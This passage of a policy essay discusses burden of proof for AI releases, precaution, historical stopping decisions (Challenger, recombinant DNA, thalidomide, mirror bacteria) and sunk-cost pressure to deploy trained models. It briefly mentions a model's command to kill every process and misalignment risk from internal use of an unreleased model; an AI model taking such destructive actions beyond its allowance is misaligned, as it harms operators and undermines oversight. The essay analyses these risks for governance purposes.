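A common objection to giving developers the burden of proof is that nobody can prove a new technology safe. If regulators had demanded such proof for cars or aircraft, the argument goes, nobody would have been allowed to build them.

This is a good objection to a standard of certainty, but a safety case only has to show that serious harm is unlikely in a particular setting. A lab might show this for 100 closely monitored testers long before it could for 100 million customers. It could then use what it learned from the testers to argue for a wider release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects that a duty to show safety would encourage phased releases for this reason, though it concedes that safety cases are harder to write for models with many interacting abilities.

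The reply works less well for a system so capable that even a small trial could end in an irreversible failure, because a limited release would not make it safe to study. If nobody can make a good argument for running the system, a duty to prove safety does forbid it, possibly for a long time. Whether that is a flaw in the rule depends mainly on how likely the failure is.

### Does precaution forbid every option?

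In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised the more fundamental objection that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. If a regulator keeps a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe, some patients may die for lack of it. The principle would then forbid both approving the drug and withholding it.

Delaying an AI model can be dangerous too. Defenders may go without a tool that finds flaws in their software, sick people may wait longer for new medicines, and a more careless company may take the lead. A lab that had to prove every option safe before choosing it could therefore neither release the model nor hold it back.

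Sunstein's argument defeats the idea that a lab should always hold back when in doubt, but it doesn't show that the burden of proof should fall on the people who want to wait. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also describes a weaker version of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty can justify restrictions but doesn't require them. Sunstein accepted special precautions against catastrophes, as long as people also consider the costs and risks of taking them.

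A lab can decide who bears the burden of proof by asking which mistake would be harder to correct. Waiting a month to release a safe model loses a month of benefits, but a lab that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't get them back. This is a good reason to put the burden on people who want to publish weights. It is a weaker reason to put it on people who want to give hospitals a security tool that the lab can switch off, especially if attackers already have something similar.

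### Companies as judges of their own evidence

A burden of proof constrains a company only if someone else can decide whether the company has met it. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor doesn't also decide the verdict, but the managers who want to launch an AI model may also decide whether the evidence is good enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, before a model is released, there is no established way to check its developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

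The EU code requires companies to use outside evaluators, but there are exceptions. According to the entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company can do without them if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. California's ban on misleading statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so an optimistic but sincere risk assessment might go unpunished.

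*Affirmative safety* (2024) would give regulators more power by having them set the highest acceptable risk and requiring developers to show that they were below it. The evidence could include safety culture and emergency readiness as well as technical tests. Nuclear regulators already look for weaknesses in safety culture, but they can send inspectors into a plant. An AI regulator that had to rely on a company's own description of its culture would learn very little.

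Regulators also need enough experts to question what companies tell them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, they wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, even though they expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Those companies know far more about their models than any outsider, so a regulator without enough specialists would mostly have to accept their explanations.

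## Stopping without proof of danger in other fields

People in other fields have also had to choose between stopping and going ahead before anyone could prove a danger was real. NASA and one of its suppliers faced this choice the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, and they went ahead. Biologists and a drug regulator, also without proof, chose to stop.

### The night before the Challenger launch

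On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at Cape Canaveral to fall as low as 18°F overnight. This worried engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between the boosters' segments. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup. Cold rubber is stiff, and a stiff ring might move too slowly to seal the joint when the rocket ignited.

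The engineers had some evidence for this, according to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident. On the coldest launch until then, in January 1985, the seals were at 53°F and soot blew past the primary ring in several joints. Later that year, Thiokol squeezed a ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart the way the metal in a joint moves during ignition. At 100°F the ring kept touching the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

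However, soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. When people on a conference call with NASA that evening asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying to get more data since October. The engineers recommended against launching with seals colder than 53°F because they had no experience below that temperature.

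Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said NASA might not be able to launch until April under such a rule. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but would not launch over its objection, so Thiokol could stop the launch by maintaining that objection.

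Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly describes the discussion in *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, published by the Online Ethics Center. Jerry Mason, the senior manager, asked in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. He then told Bob Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Only the four top managers voted. At about 11 p.m., Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and recommended a launch.

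Challenger took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Lund later told the Presidential Commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its rockets were ready. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers couldn't prove it. He didn't realize until days later that the burden of proof had reversed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have proved that all the seals would fail, since five of them held.

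In the earlier inequality, r was probably high and the loss from delay small. Waiting for a warmer day would have removed the extra risk from the cold, and Thiokol had at first suggested waiting only until the next afternoon. Mulloy was thinking about the loss from a permanent rule, which was much larger. NASA could have postponed this one launch and argued about the rule later.

### What the flight records showed

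The evidence was also stronger than anyone on the call realized. The managers compared only the flights that had damaged O-rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission included the flights without damage and found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

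7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.3%.

Another possible cause of the damage was the air pressure NASA used to check the joints for leaks, which it had raised in early 1984, before all four cold flights. The higher pressure made damage more likely. But six of the 15 flights after that change had damage in these joints, including all four cold ones. If cold had no effect, the chance that all four would be among the six damaged flights is only about 1%.

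The statistician Edward Tufte argued that the engineers had the right information, and blamed them for failing to display it clearly. The Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* objects that Tufte judged them without being sure of the facts. Either way, neither Thiokol nor NASA had carefully analyzed the flight history. A short delay would have allowed time for that analysis and for the weather to warm up.

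### Six waivers and two explanations

NASA had let shuttles fly with O-ring problems for years. In April 1985 a primary ring in a booster's nozzle failed to seal at all, and hot gas damaged the backup. NASA responded with a "launch constraint", a formal status for a serious unsolved problem. Mulloy then waived it for six flights in a row. The constraint concerned a different joint from the one that failed on Challenger, but Boisjoly warned in a July 1985 memo that the same failure could happen in that joint and kill people.

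The senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The Presidential Commission concluded that NASA had compromised safety by granting the waivers, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to please a major customer. Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette, because each safe return made people more willing to accept the same damage on the next flight.

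The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the accident for about ten years and reached a different conclusion. At first she thought managers had clearly broken rules to stay on schedule. In *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), she explains how NASA's documents changed her mind. A launch constraint required an extra review, not a halt to flights, and a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done the review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had shocked Feynman, appeared in risk assessments for parts throughout the shuttle.

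Vaughan found that, flight after flight, engineers noticed damage, treated it as a possible danger, analyzed it and decided it was acceptable. If the next flight came back safely, that decision became a precedent. She called this the "normalization of deviance". The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the earlier assessments that called the risk acceptable. The reviews also lost detail as they moved up the organization, so a day of argument at the lowest level could reach the top as two pages and a ten-minute talk. She concluded that the accident was a "mistake, not misconduct".

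Vaughan also thinks the commission's choice of witnesses made the dispute look too much like good engineers against bad managers. Of the fifteen working engineers on the conference call, investigators called only those who had opposed the launch, seven in all, to testify. But Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room at Thiokol had spoken in favor of launching. He also disliked Vaughan's account and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

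Vaughan's explanation fits the six waivers better than the idea that managers knowingly gambled. But NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, and the commission found that they had not done so. The vote at Thiokol is also hard to call routine, because the managers excluded the people who knew most about the seals. Even so, Boisjoly testified that managers had a right to overrule engineers, which supports Vaughan's view that people were following the norms of their workplace.

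Her account is more worrying for AI labs than a story about a few reckless managers, because a lab could follow its procedures and still get used to warning signs. NASA's engineers were reassured when a damaged seal held, much as OpenAI gave a low severity rating to its model's failed command to kill every process.

NASA kept the habit after the Challenger disaster. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of foam hit the wing during launch, and investigators reached similar conclusions. Vaughan later recalled a woman at a NASA lunch who burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again" (Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*).

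### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, often *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Some feared that altered bacteria could escape and spread new diseases, but nobody had seen this happen.

Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already given up a plan to put DNA from a tumor virus into bacteria. Time's *Doomsday* reports that he and his colleague Stanley Cohen then began receiving requests for materials from scientists planning the same kind of experiment. Researchers at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Berg.

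Paul Berg met a small group of scientists at MIT in April 1974. That July they published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. One kind used DNA from animal tumor viruses, and the other could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The letter left scientists plenty of other work to do because the group had realized, as Berg later recalled, that "not every conceivable experiment was dangerous" (DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*).

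Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. For riskier experiments, researchers would use more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The participants still ruled out a few of the most dangerous experiments.

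In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them a few years later, as scientists gained experience and the feared outbreaks did not happen. The precautions may have prevented an accident, or the original fear may have been exaggerated. Either way, the scientists had paused only some of their work for a few months to find out more.

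### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960, the company William S. Merrell asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide. It was a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain, where pregnant women also took it for morning sickness. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier.

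The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 allowed a company to start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. But the FDA could refuse a drug if the company had not tested its safety adequately, or if the tests did not show that it was safe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed Merrell's application to sell thalidomide, therefore didn't need evidence of harm to block it. Each time she found the application incomplete, Merrell had to resubmit it and the 60 days started over.

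Kelsey thought Merrell was relying too much on doctors' testimonials and too little on careful studies. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve problems in their hands and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She wondered whether the drug might also harm a fetus, and in May she asked Merrell for evidence that it was safe during pregnancy. The company had none, but it kept pressing the FDA for approval.

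That November, a German doctor linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany. Merrell gave up its American application in March 1962. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only about 17 of the known cases were in the United States. Some of those came from the more than two million tablets Merrell had given to doctors for testing, which the law allowed before a drug was approved. Later that year, Congress tightened the rules so that the FDA had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it.

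Neither Kelsey nor Boisjoly could prove the danger they suspected. Kelsey could withhold approval because the law required the company to supply the missing data, but on the night of the conference call the lack of data weakened Boisjoly's case. Kelsey also worked for an agency that earned nothing from the drug, while the managers who overruled Boisjoly depended on NASA for a major contract.

### Mirror-image bacteria

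More recently, scientists have asked one another not to create mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might not recognize it, and few natural predators could eat it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

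In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to attempts to make mirror bacteria. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that they also published a 299-page technical report on the danger. Some of them had worked toward mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and they believed nobody was trying to make mirror bacteria at the time.

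Since then, UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they won't support such work, according to the environmental news site ECOticias. The restraint still depends heavily on voluntary promises. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation.

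Scientists are still building parts of a mirror cell, partly because drugs made from mirror-image molecules could last longer. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already made several of its basic parts, including enzymes, according to BBC Science Focus. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published by the research organization RAND in November, says scientists might be able to create mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years.

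The World Health Organization wants to allow research on useful mirror molecules but rule out mirror organisms that can reproduce (ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026)). Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, so a promise not to make one is easy to keep now, but it will become harder once a laboratory has most of the parts needed.

### Which conditions held at AI labs

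| Case | Who had to stop | Money at stake | Who could refuse | Length of the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | NASA | NASA's schedule, Thiokol's contract | Managers at NASA and Thiokol | None; hours or days might have been enough |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small research field | Little at the time | Each scientist; later, funders | About seven months |
| Thalidomide, 1960–62 | One company | American sales of a popular drug | The FDA, by law | About 18 months, then the company gave up |
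| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Researchers in several countries | Little so far | Scientists and funders | Indefinite |
| AI labs, 2026 | Several competing companies | Very large sums | The labs' managers; sometimes governments | Mostly weeks |

The AI pauses of 2026 most resembled the pause on recombinant DNA because both were limited and temporary, and OpenAI, like the biologists, used the time to improve containment. Only a few companies build the most capable models, which should also make restraint easier to arrange.

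Berg's colleagues publicly asked everyone to stop at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic paused separately, and Anthropic didn't disclose its pause until later. The biologists competed for discoveries and prestige, so competition alone doesn't make a joint pause impossible. But they had much less money at stake, and the biotechnology industry barely existed.

The AI labs' financial position was more like Thiokol's or Merrell's. Merrell stopped because an outside official, Kelsey, could refuse its application, whereas Thiokol's managers could overrule their own engineers. In 2026 the labs had no equivalent of Kelsey, since the US government restricted models only case by case.

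A lab could give someone inside the company a similar power to refuse, but it would also have to protect that person from managers who want to launch. Kelsey's method wouldn't fully transfer, because she could ask Merrell for ordinary drug studies, while a safety official at a lab might have to ask for evidence that nobody knows how to produce.

Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most, but they show that people can stop without proof of danger, sometimes without a law requiring it. No company in these cases gave up its main product for years because of a danger it could not prove, which is what some critics want from AI labs.

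### The cases people remember

These cases are famous partly because of how they turned out. If thalidomide had been harmless, few people would know Kelsey's name, and those who did might think of her as a slow official who kept a useful drug from patients. There is no complete list of the times people stopped because of a danger that turned out not to exist, so we can't learn from famous cases how often caution does more good than harm.

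Historians can make a similar mistake within a single case. Vaughan warns that people who know about a disaster tend to look for the bad decisions that led to it. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier got another flight delayed by two months. NASA delayed launches so often that the press complained. It had postponed Challenger's last mission three times and the previous shuttle flight seven times.

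It was therefore fairly normal for NASA to delay a launch without proof of danger, at least for a short time. If Thiokol's managers had kept recommending against the launch that night, Challenger would probably have flown on a warmer day, and hardly anyone would remember the decision.

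## The pressure to use a model once it has been trained

It is harder for a lab to decide against using a model after a training run than before one. The lab has already paid for the training, and if it gives up the finished model for good, it loses everything the model would have earned. By contrast, when NASA postponed a shuttle flight, it still had the shuttle and could fly it later.

Once a model has been trained, releasing it becomes more attractive even to a manager who ignores past spending completely, because the lab can still collect the revenue and no longer has to pay for the training. People often blame the pressure to release on the sunk-cost fallacy, which is treating money or effort that can't be recovered as a reason to carry on. A manager commits it by arguing that the lab has spent too much on a model not to release it. Remedies for the fallacy do little about the first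 kind of reasoning, which is sound.

### How the calculation changes during training

Suppose a model would cost 1,000 to train (in millions of dollars, say). The lab expects it to earn 1,100 and to do 300 of harm on average. The lab should not start, because

1,100 − 300 − 1,000 = −200.

Now suppose the lab trains the model anyway, perhaps because it expected less harm at first. The 1,000 has been spent whatever the lab does next, so releasing the model is worth 1,100 − 300 = 800 and withholding it is worth 0. Release is now the better choice, even though the model is no safer than before.

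Before training, a refusal costs the lab only its expected profit of 100, so it should refuse if the expected harm is more than that. After training, a refusal costs the full 1,100 of revenue. The limit rises steadily in between:

| Spent so far | Still to pay | The lab should stop if expected harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 500 | 500 | 600 |
| 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,100 |

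*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes Thomas Edison using the same reasoning in the 1880s. His lamp factory had spare capacity, and he worked out that he could make 25% more lamps while adding only 2% to his costs. He sold the extra lamps in Europe for less than the full cost of making them and still profited, because he had to pay for the factory anyway.

The fallacy changes the decision only when release is a bad idea even without counting the cost of training. If tests on the finished model raised the expected harm to 1,300, releasing it would lose 200. The lab should then write off the 1,000 it had spent on training, but a manager who couldn't bear to waste it would release the model.

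A lab that can't withhold a finished model may also be wrong to train it. Suppose the 300 of expected harm comes from a 10% chance of a flaw that would do 3,000 of harm, tests on the finished model will reveal the flaw, and the expected revenue is 1,150. A lab that releases the model whatever the tests show loses 150 on average, after subtracting the expected harm and the 1,000 training cost. A lab that withholds a flawed model collects the revenue 90% of the time, or 1,035 on average, and makes 35 after the training cost.

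These sums include harm to everyone. If the lab expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it would expect the original project to be profitable from the beginning (1,100 − 30 − 1,000 = 70).

### Experiments on money already spent

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested the sunk cost fallacy on customers at Ohio University's theater. In 1982, they randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket the normal $15, $13 or $8. After the psychologists excluded six people who had come as couples, 54 remained. Those who paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets for the first five plays, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Everyone could see the same plays, so the price should have made no difference once they had paid it. For the last five plays, the groups no longer differed significantly.

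This famous result is rather weak. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Across the whole season, price had no significant effect.

Arkes and Blumer got a much bigger difference from a question about an imaginary company. They asked students whether to spend the last 10% of a $10 million budget to finish a plane that radar can't detect, after a rival had started selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 said yes. Of 60 students told that the company had not started such a plane and would have to spend $1 million on it, 10 said yes. Students who were told about the earlier spending also gave the plane a better chance of financial success, 41% compared with 34%.

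Sound reasoning may explain some of this difference. In the first version, $1 million buys the last part of a $10 million plane, while in the second it buys a whole plane that is presumably much cheaper and worse. The psychologists tried to rule this out by raising the cost of the new project to $10 million, and again only 10 of 60 students agreed to it. But those students had to pay ten times as much. The theater study is a cleaner test because nobody had to pay anything more.

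A much larger study suggests that the fallacy is real but modest. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, asked 6,330 people in 36 groups to imagine having a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day. People were keener to go if they were told to imagine they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. The difference was 0.27 standard deviations, which means that if you picked one person at random from each condition, the one who imagined paying would be keener about 58% of the time.

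*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 published results and found a higher average, 0.50. That is probably too high, since journals tend to prefer positive findings, whereas Klein and colleagues reported every group they tested. Some field evidence also counts against a sunk-cost effect. In a large experiment in Zambia that Roth and colleagues describe, the price households had paid for a water purifier did not affect how much they used it.

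Roth and colleagues found an average sunk-cost effect of 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for and 0.44 for decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project, a difference that could be due to chance. Releasing a finished model is mostly the first kind of decision, and continuing a training run is the second. For things already paid for, the effect seemed to weaken as people's memory of the payment faded, but for unfinished projects it seemed strongest when a long time had passed between investments. A lab that waits a few months before deciding on a release might therefore care less about what it spent, though nobody has tested this on anything like an AI model.

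Knowing about the sunk cost fallacy doesn't seem to help much. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had already paid for, and about a third chose the more expensive one even though they expected to enjoy it less. Economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester did no better than psychology students. Arkes and Blumer thought people stick with what they have paid for because they don't want to seem wasteful. Zhu and Feldman, in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, repeated three later studies of this explanation and confirmed two.

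### Whether personal responsibility makes it worse

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, argued that people do this partly to justify their own earlier decisions. In a typical version of his experiment, participants play an executive who invests an imaginary $8 million in either consumer or industrial products. They learn whether the investment did well or badly, then divide another $10 million between the two. Other participants are told that a predecessor made the first investment. Staw's business students put more money into their own choice when it had failed than when it had succeeded.

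Later researchers have had trouble repeating this. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people and found no escalation; participants gave more money to the more promising project. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result.

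The broader literature supports an effect of past spending more than it supports Staw's explanation. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, reviewed more than 160 studies and found that people who had already spent more money or time were more likely to escalate. But it made no difference whether participants had made the first decision themselves or the experimenters had assigned it to them, though it should have if people escalate to defend their own choices.

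The best evidence for Staw's claim comes from experiments with real money. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), 51 people played a poker-like card game against a computer for a bonus of up to €7.80. They could pay to reveal another card or quit, and each card cost twice as much as the one before. In half the rounds, the computer had made the first bets for them. Players were more likely to carry on after their own bets than after the computer's, and two further experiments gave the same result. People who weren't responsible for the earlier bets more often made the opposite mistake of quitting a good round too soon.

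The effect of past spending is the more reliable of these findings. Personal responsibility may add to it, but a lab can't count on fixing the problem by changing who is responsible.

### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The most famous case in a real organization is the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. When the Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966, it expected to pay $75 million. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) describes how the cost rose to more than $5 billion over the next 23 years. The company then abandoned Shoreham under an agreement with New York State, without ever putting it into operation. An audit by the New York State Comptroller gives the company's own figure of $5.6 billion for construction, and another $965 million for closing the plant and related costs.

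A company can spend more on a project than it is worth without committing the sunk-cost fallacy, if it reasons soundly from bad forecasts. Suppose a plant will earn $3 billion once it opens, and the company always believes it needs $1 billion more to finish. On that forecast, it should carry on each time. If the forecast is wrong often enough, the company will spend $5 billion on a plant worth $3 billion. Its mistake would be to keep trusting its forecasts. The fallacy may contribute to that mistake, since the students who knew about past spending on the radar-proof plane were more optimistic about its success.

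In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, the writer Gwern thinks the convincing examples of the sunk cost fallacy in organizations probably have causes other than psychology, such as competition. The Shoreham case can't settle this, because researchers chose to study it after it had become notorious, and companies that quit failing projects early attract less attention.

Some people use sunk costs deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear executive who wanted the industry to start building plants before its opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the license, the executive said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". A lab could put its own safety reviewers in the same position by asking for their approval only after the model is trained. They would then have to argue against 1,100 of revenue, instead of the 100 of profit at stake before training.

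### What the labs' decisions reveal

There is little direct evidence that past spending has led a lab to release a model. Accounts by insiders and reporters of the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Bard emphasize rivals, deadlines and users' reactions, not the money already spent. Labs do sometimes leave a finished model unreleased for months, as when Meta postponed Behemoth and Anthropic held back its first chatbot.

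As far as the public knows, labs have rarely given up a valuable finished model for good because it was dangerous. They have usually delayed it, restricted it or added safeguards, as Anthropic did before it offered the public a model comparable to Mythos Preview. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. A lab that has already paid for training and can still earn revenue from the model has a reason to release it, so the sunk cost fallacy isn't needed to explain this pattern. You would also expect the same pattern if the safeguards and tests were good.

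A better test for the sunk cost fallacy would compare two models with the same expected revenue and risk, one of which had cost far more to train. Managers who reasoned soundly would be equally willing to release either model, while those who committed the fallacy would be more eager to release the expensive one. Outsiders can't make this comparison, because labs rarely publish what a single model cost or what they expected it to earn. The comparison is also complicated by the fact that more expensive models tend to be more capable, which raises both their expected revenue and their risk.

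A lab that stops a training run can't recover the computing time it has used, but it can use the same chips for something else, as OpenAI did after the Astra finding. If a lab has committed years in advance to paying for chips, it owes that money whether or not it releases a particular model, so the commitment alone is not a reason to release it.

The promise does matter if the lab can't pay without the model's revenue. Suppose withholding the model in the example would create a 10% chance of bankruptcy, which would cost the owners 5,000. The expected cost of withholding it would then rise from 1,100 to 1,600. Investors can have a similar influence. The money they have already put in is gone, but they may refuse to provide more if the lab has nothing new to sell. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares in 2026, so they needed investors' confidence. Managers who worry about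 this aren't committing the sunk cost fallacy, because they are considering future losses. However, most of those losses would fall on the company and its investors, while the harm from a dangerous model could fall on anyone.

### Using a model without selling it

A lab can also earn something from a model it never releases, by letting its own staff use it to write code or do research. This makes it easier to withhold the model from the public. Suppose release would bring in 1,100, including 600 from the lab's own use, and would do 900 of harm. If the only alternative were to scrap the model, release would be worth 200 and the lab would go ahead. But if 800 of the harm would come from misuse by outsiders and 100 from misalignment, keeping the model inside the lab would be worth 600 − 100 = 500. That is more than the 200 from release, so the lab should not release it.

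If the harm is the other way round, with 800 from misalignment and 100 from misuse, keeping the model inside the lab loses 200. That is worse than scrapping it or releasing it, which is still worth 200. Yet the lab would look just as cautious to outsiders as in the first case, because they could see only that it had not released the model.

Anthropic used Model 2 heavily while saying it had no plans to release it. This reduced the pressure to sell the model, but the company still faced the misalignment risk from using it internally. Such a model may also become harder to stop using as staff reorganize their work around it. OpenAI suspended its long-running model more easily because only some of its staff had started using it. It is therefore best for a lab to set its conditions for withdrawing a model before it gives staff access.

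### Stopping conditions and the temptation to rewrite them

A lab can write down before training which results would make it stop. This is a reasonable defense against the fallacy, because managers choose the limit before they have any spending to justify. In the original example, the managers would promise to withhold the model if tests showed an expected harm above 1,100.

A lab would find it much harder to commit to ignoring the sound calculation. To avoid starting a project with 300 of expected harm, it could promise never to release a model that does more than 100. If its managers believed the promise, they wouldn't start, because they could never sell the result. But if they trained the model anyway, keeping the promise would mean giving up 800 of real value, so they would have a good argument for changing the rule just when it was supposed to constrain them.

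Critics can point out that labs rewrite the conditions they set in advance when those conditions become inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its promise to hold back regardless of its rivals. Some changes are justified, since a limit set before training may turn out to be badly worded or based on a poor test. But a condition that the lab can change at any time does little to help it resist the pressure to use a model it has trained.

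One answer is to apply any loosening of the rule only to models whose training has not yet begun. Managers could still correct the rule for future models, but they couldn't loosen it to release a model they had already paid to train. Any exception would have to come from someone who gains nothing from the release. Frances Kelsey had this kind of independence when she reviewed thalidomide at the FDA, because she had no stake in the money Merrell had spent on the drug. A lab could remove someone it had appointed to this role, so a promise to an outside body would be more convincing.

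### Who decides, when, and with whose money

Another common suggestion is that someone other than the person who approved the training run should decide on the release. Kenneth Dunegan tested this in a working organization and found conditional support for it. He found no support for another remedy, which was to reduce the risk that a project will fail. At Anthropic, the same two officials have the final say on both training and release.

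The new person also has to be someone who didn't want the project originally. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people who preferred a choice but weren't responsible for it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. A successor from the same team might well share the team's enthusiasm. Outsiders can also want to continue a project. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar-proof plane as another company's project, 37 of 58 students (64%) still wanted to finish it, compared with 85% of those who imagined running the company themselves.

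A lab could instead judge its managers on how carefully they decide, and not only on how the product does. *Deescalation strategies*, an earlier comparison of ways to reduce escalation, is the usual source for remedies of this kind, but a 2021 replication did not reproduce its effects in a first experiment that closely followed the original. Neither judging managers this way nor bringing in a new decision-maker would change the sound calculation, so even an impartial newcomer who compares 1,100 of revenue with 300 of harm will release the model.

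Checks during training deal with both problems, because the lab has less to lose if it stops early. In the example, it should stop if the expected harm is above 600 at the halfway point, or above 1,100 at the end. But researchers can learn only so much about the finished model from a half-trained one, and some dangerous abilities may appear only late. A lab could split a large run into stages and pay for each stage only after studying the previous one. It would also have to resist the feeling that it is nearly done. Some researchers think that people who seem to be influenced by past spending are often just eager to finish.

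A lab whose funding doesn't depend on a single model would lose less by refusing to proceed at any stage. With enough other income, the lab in the bankruptcy example would lose 1,100 instead of 1,600 by withholding its model. But a lab with other income won't necessarily be patient. Google could leave LaMDA unreleased in 2021 because of its search business, but it had a reason to hurry once ChatGPT seemed to threaten that business.
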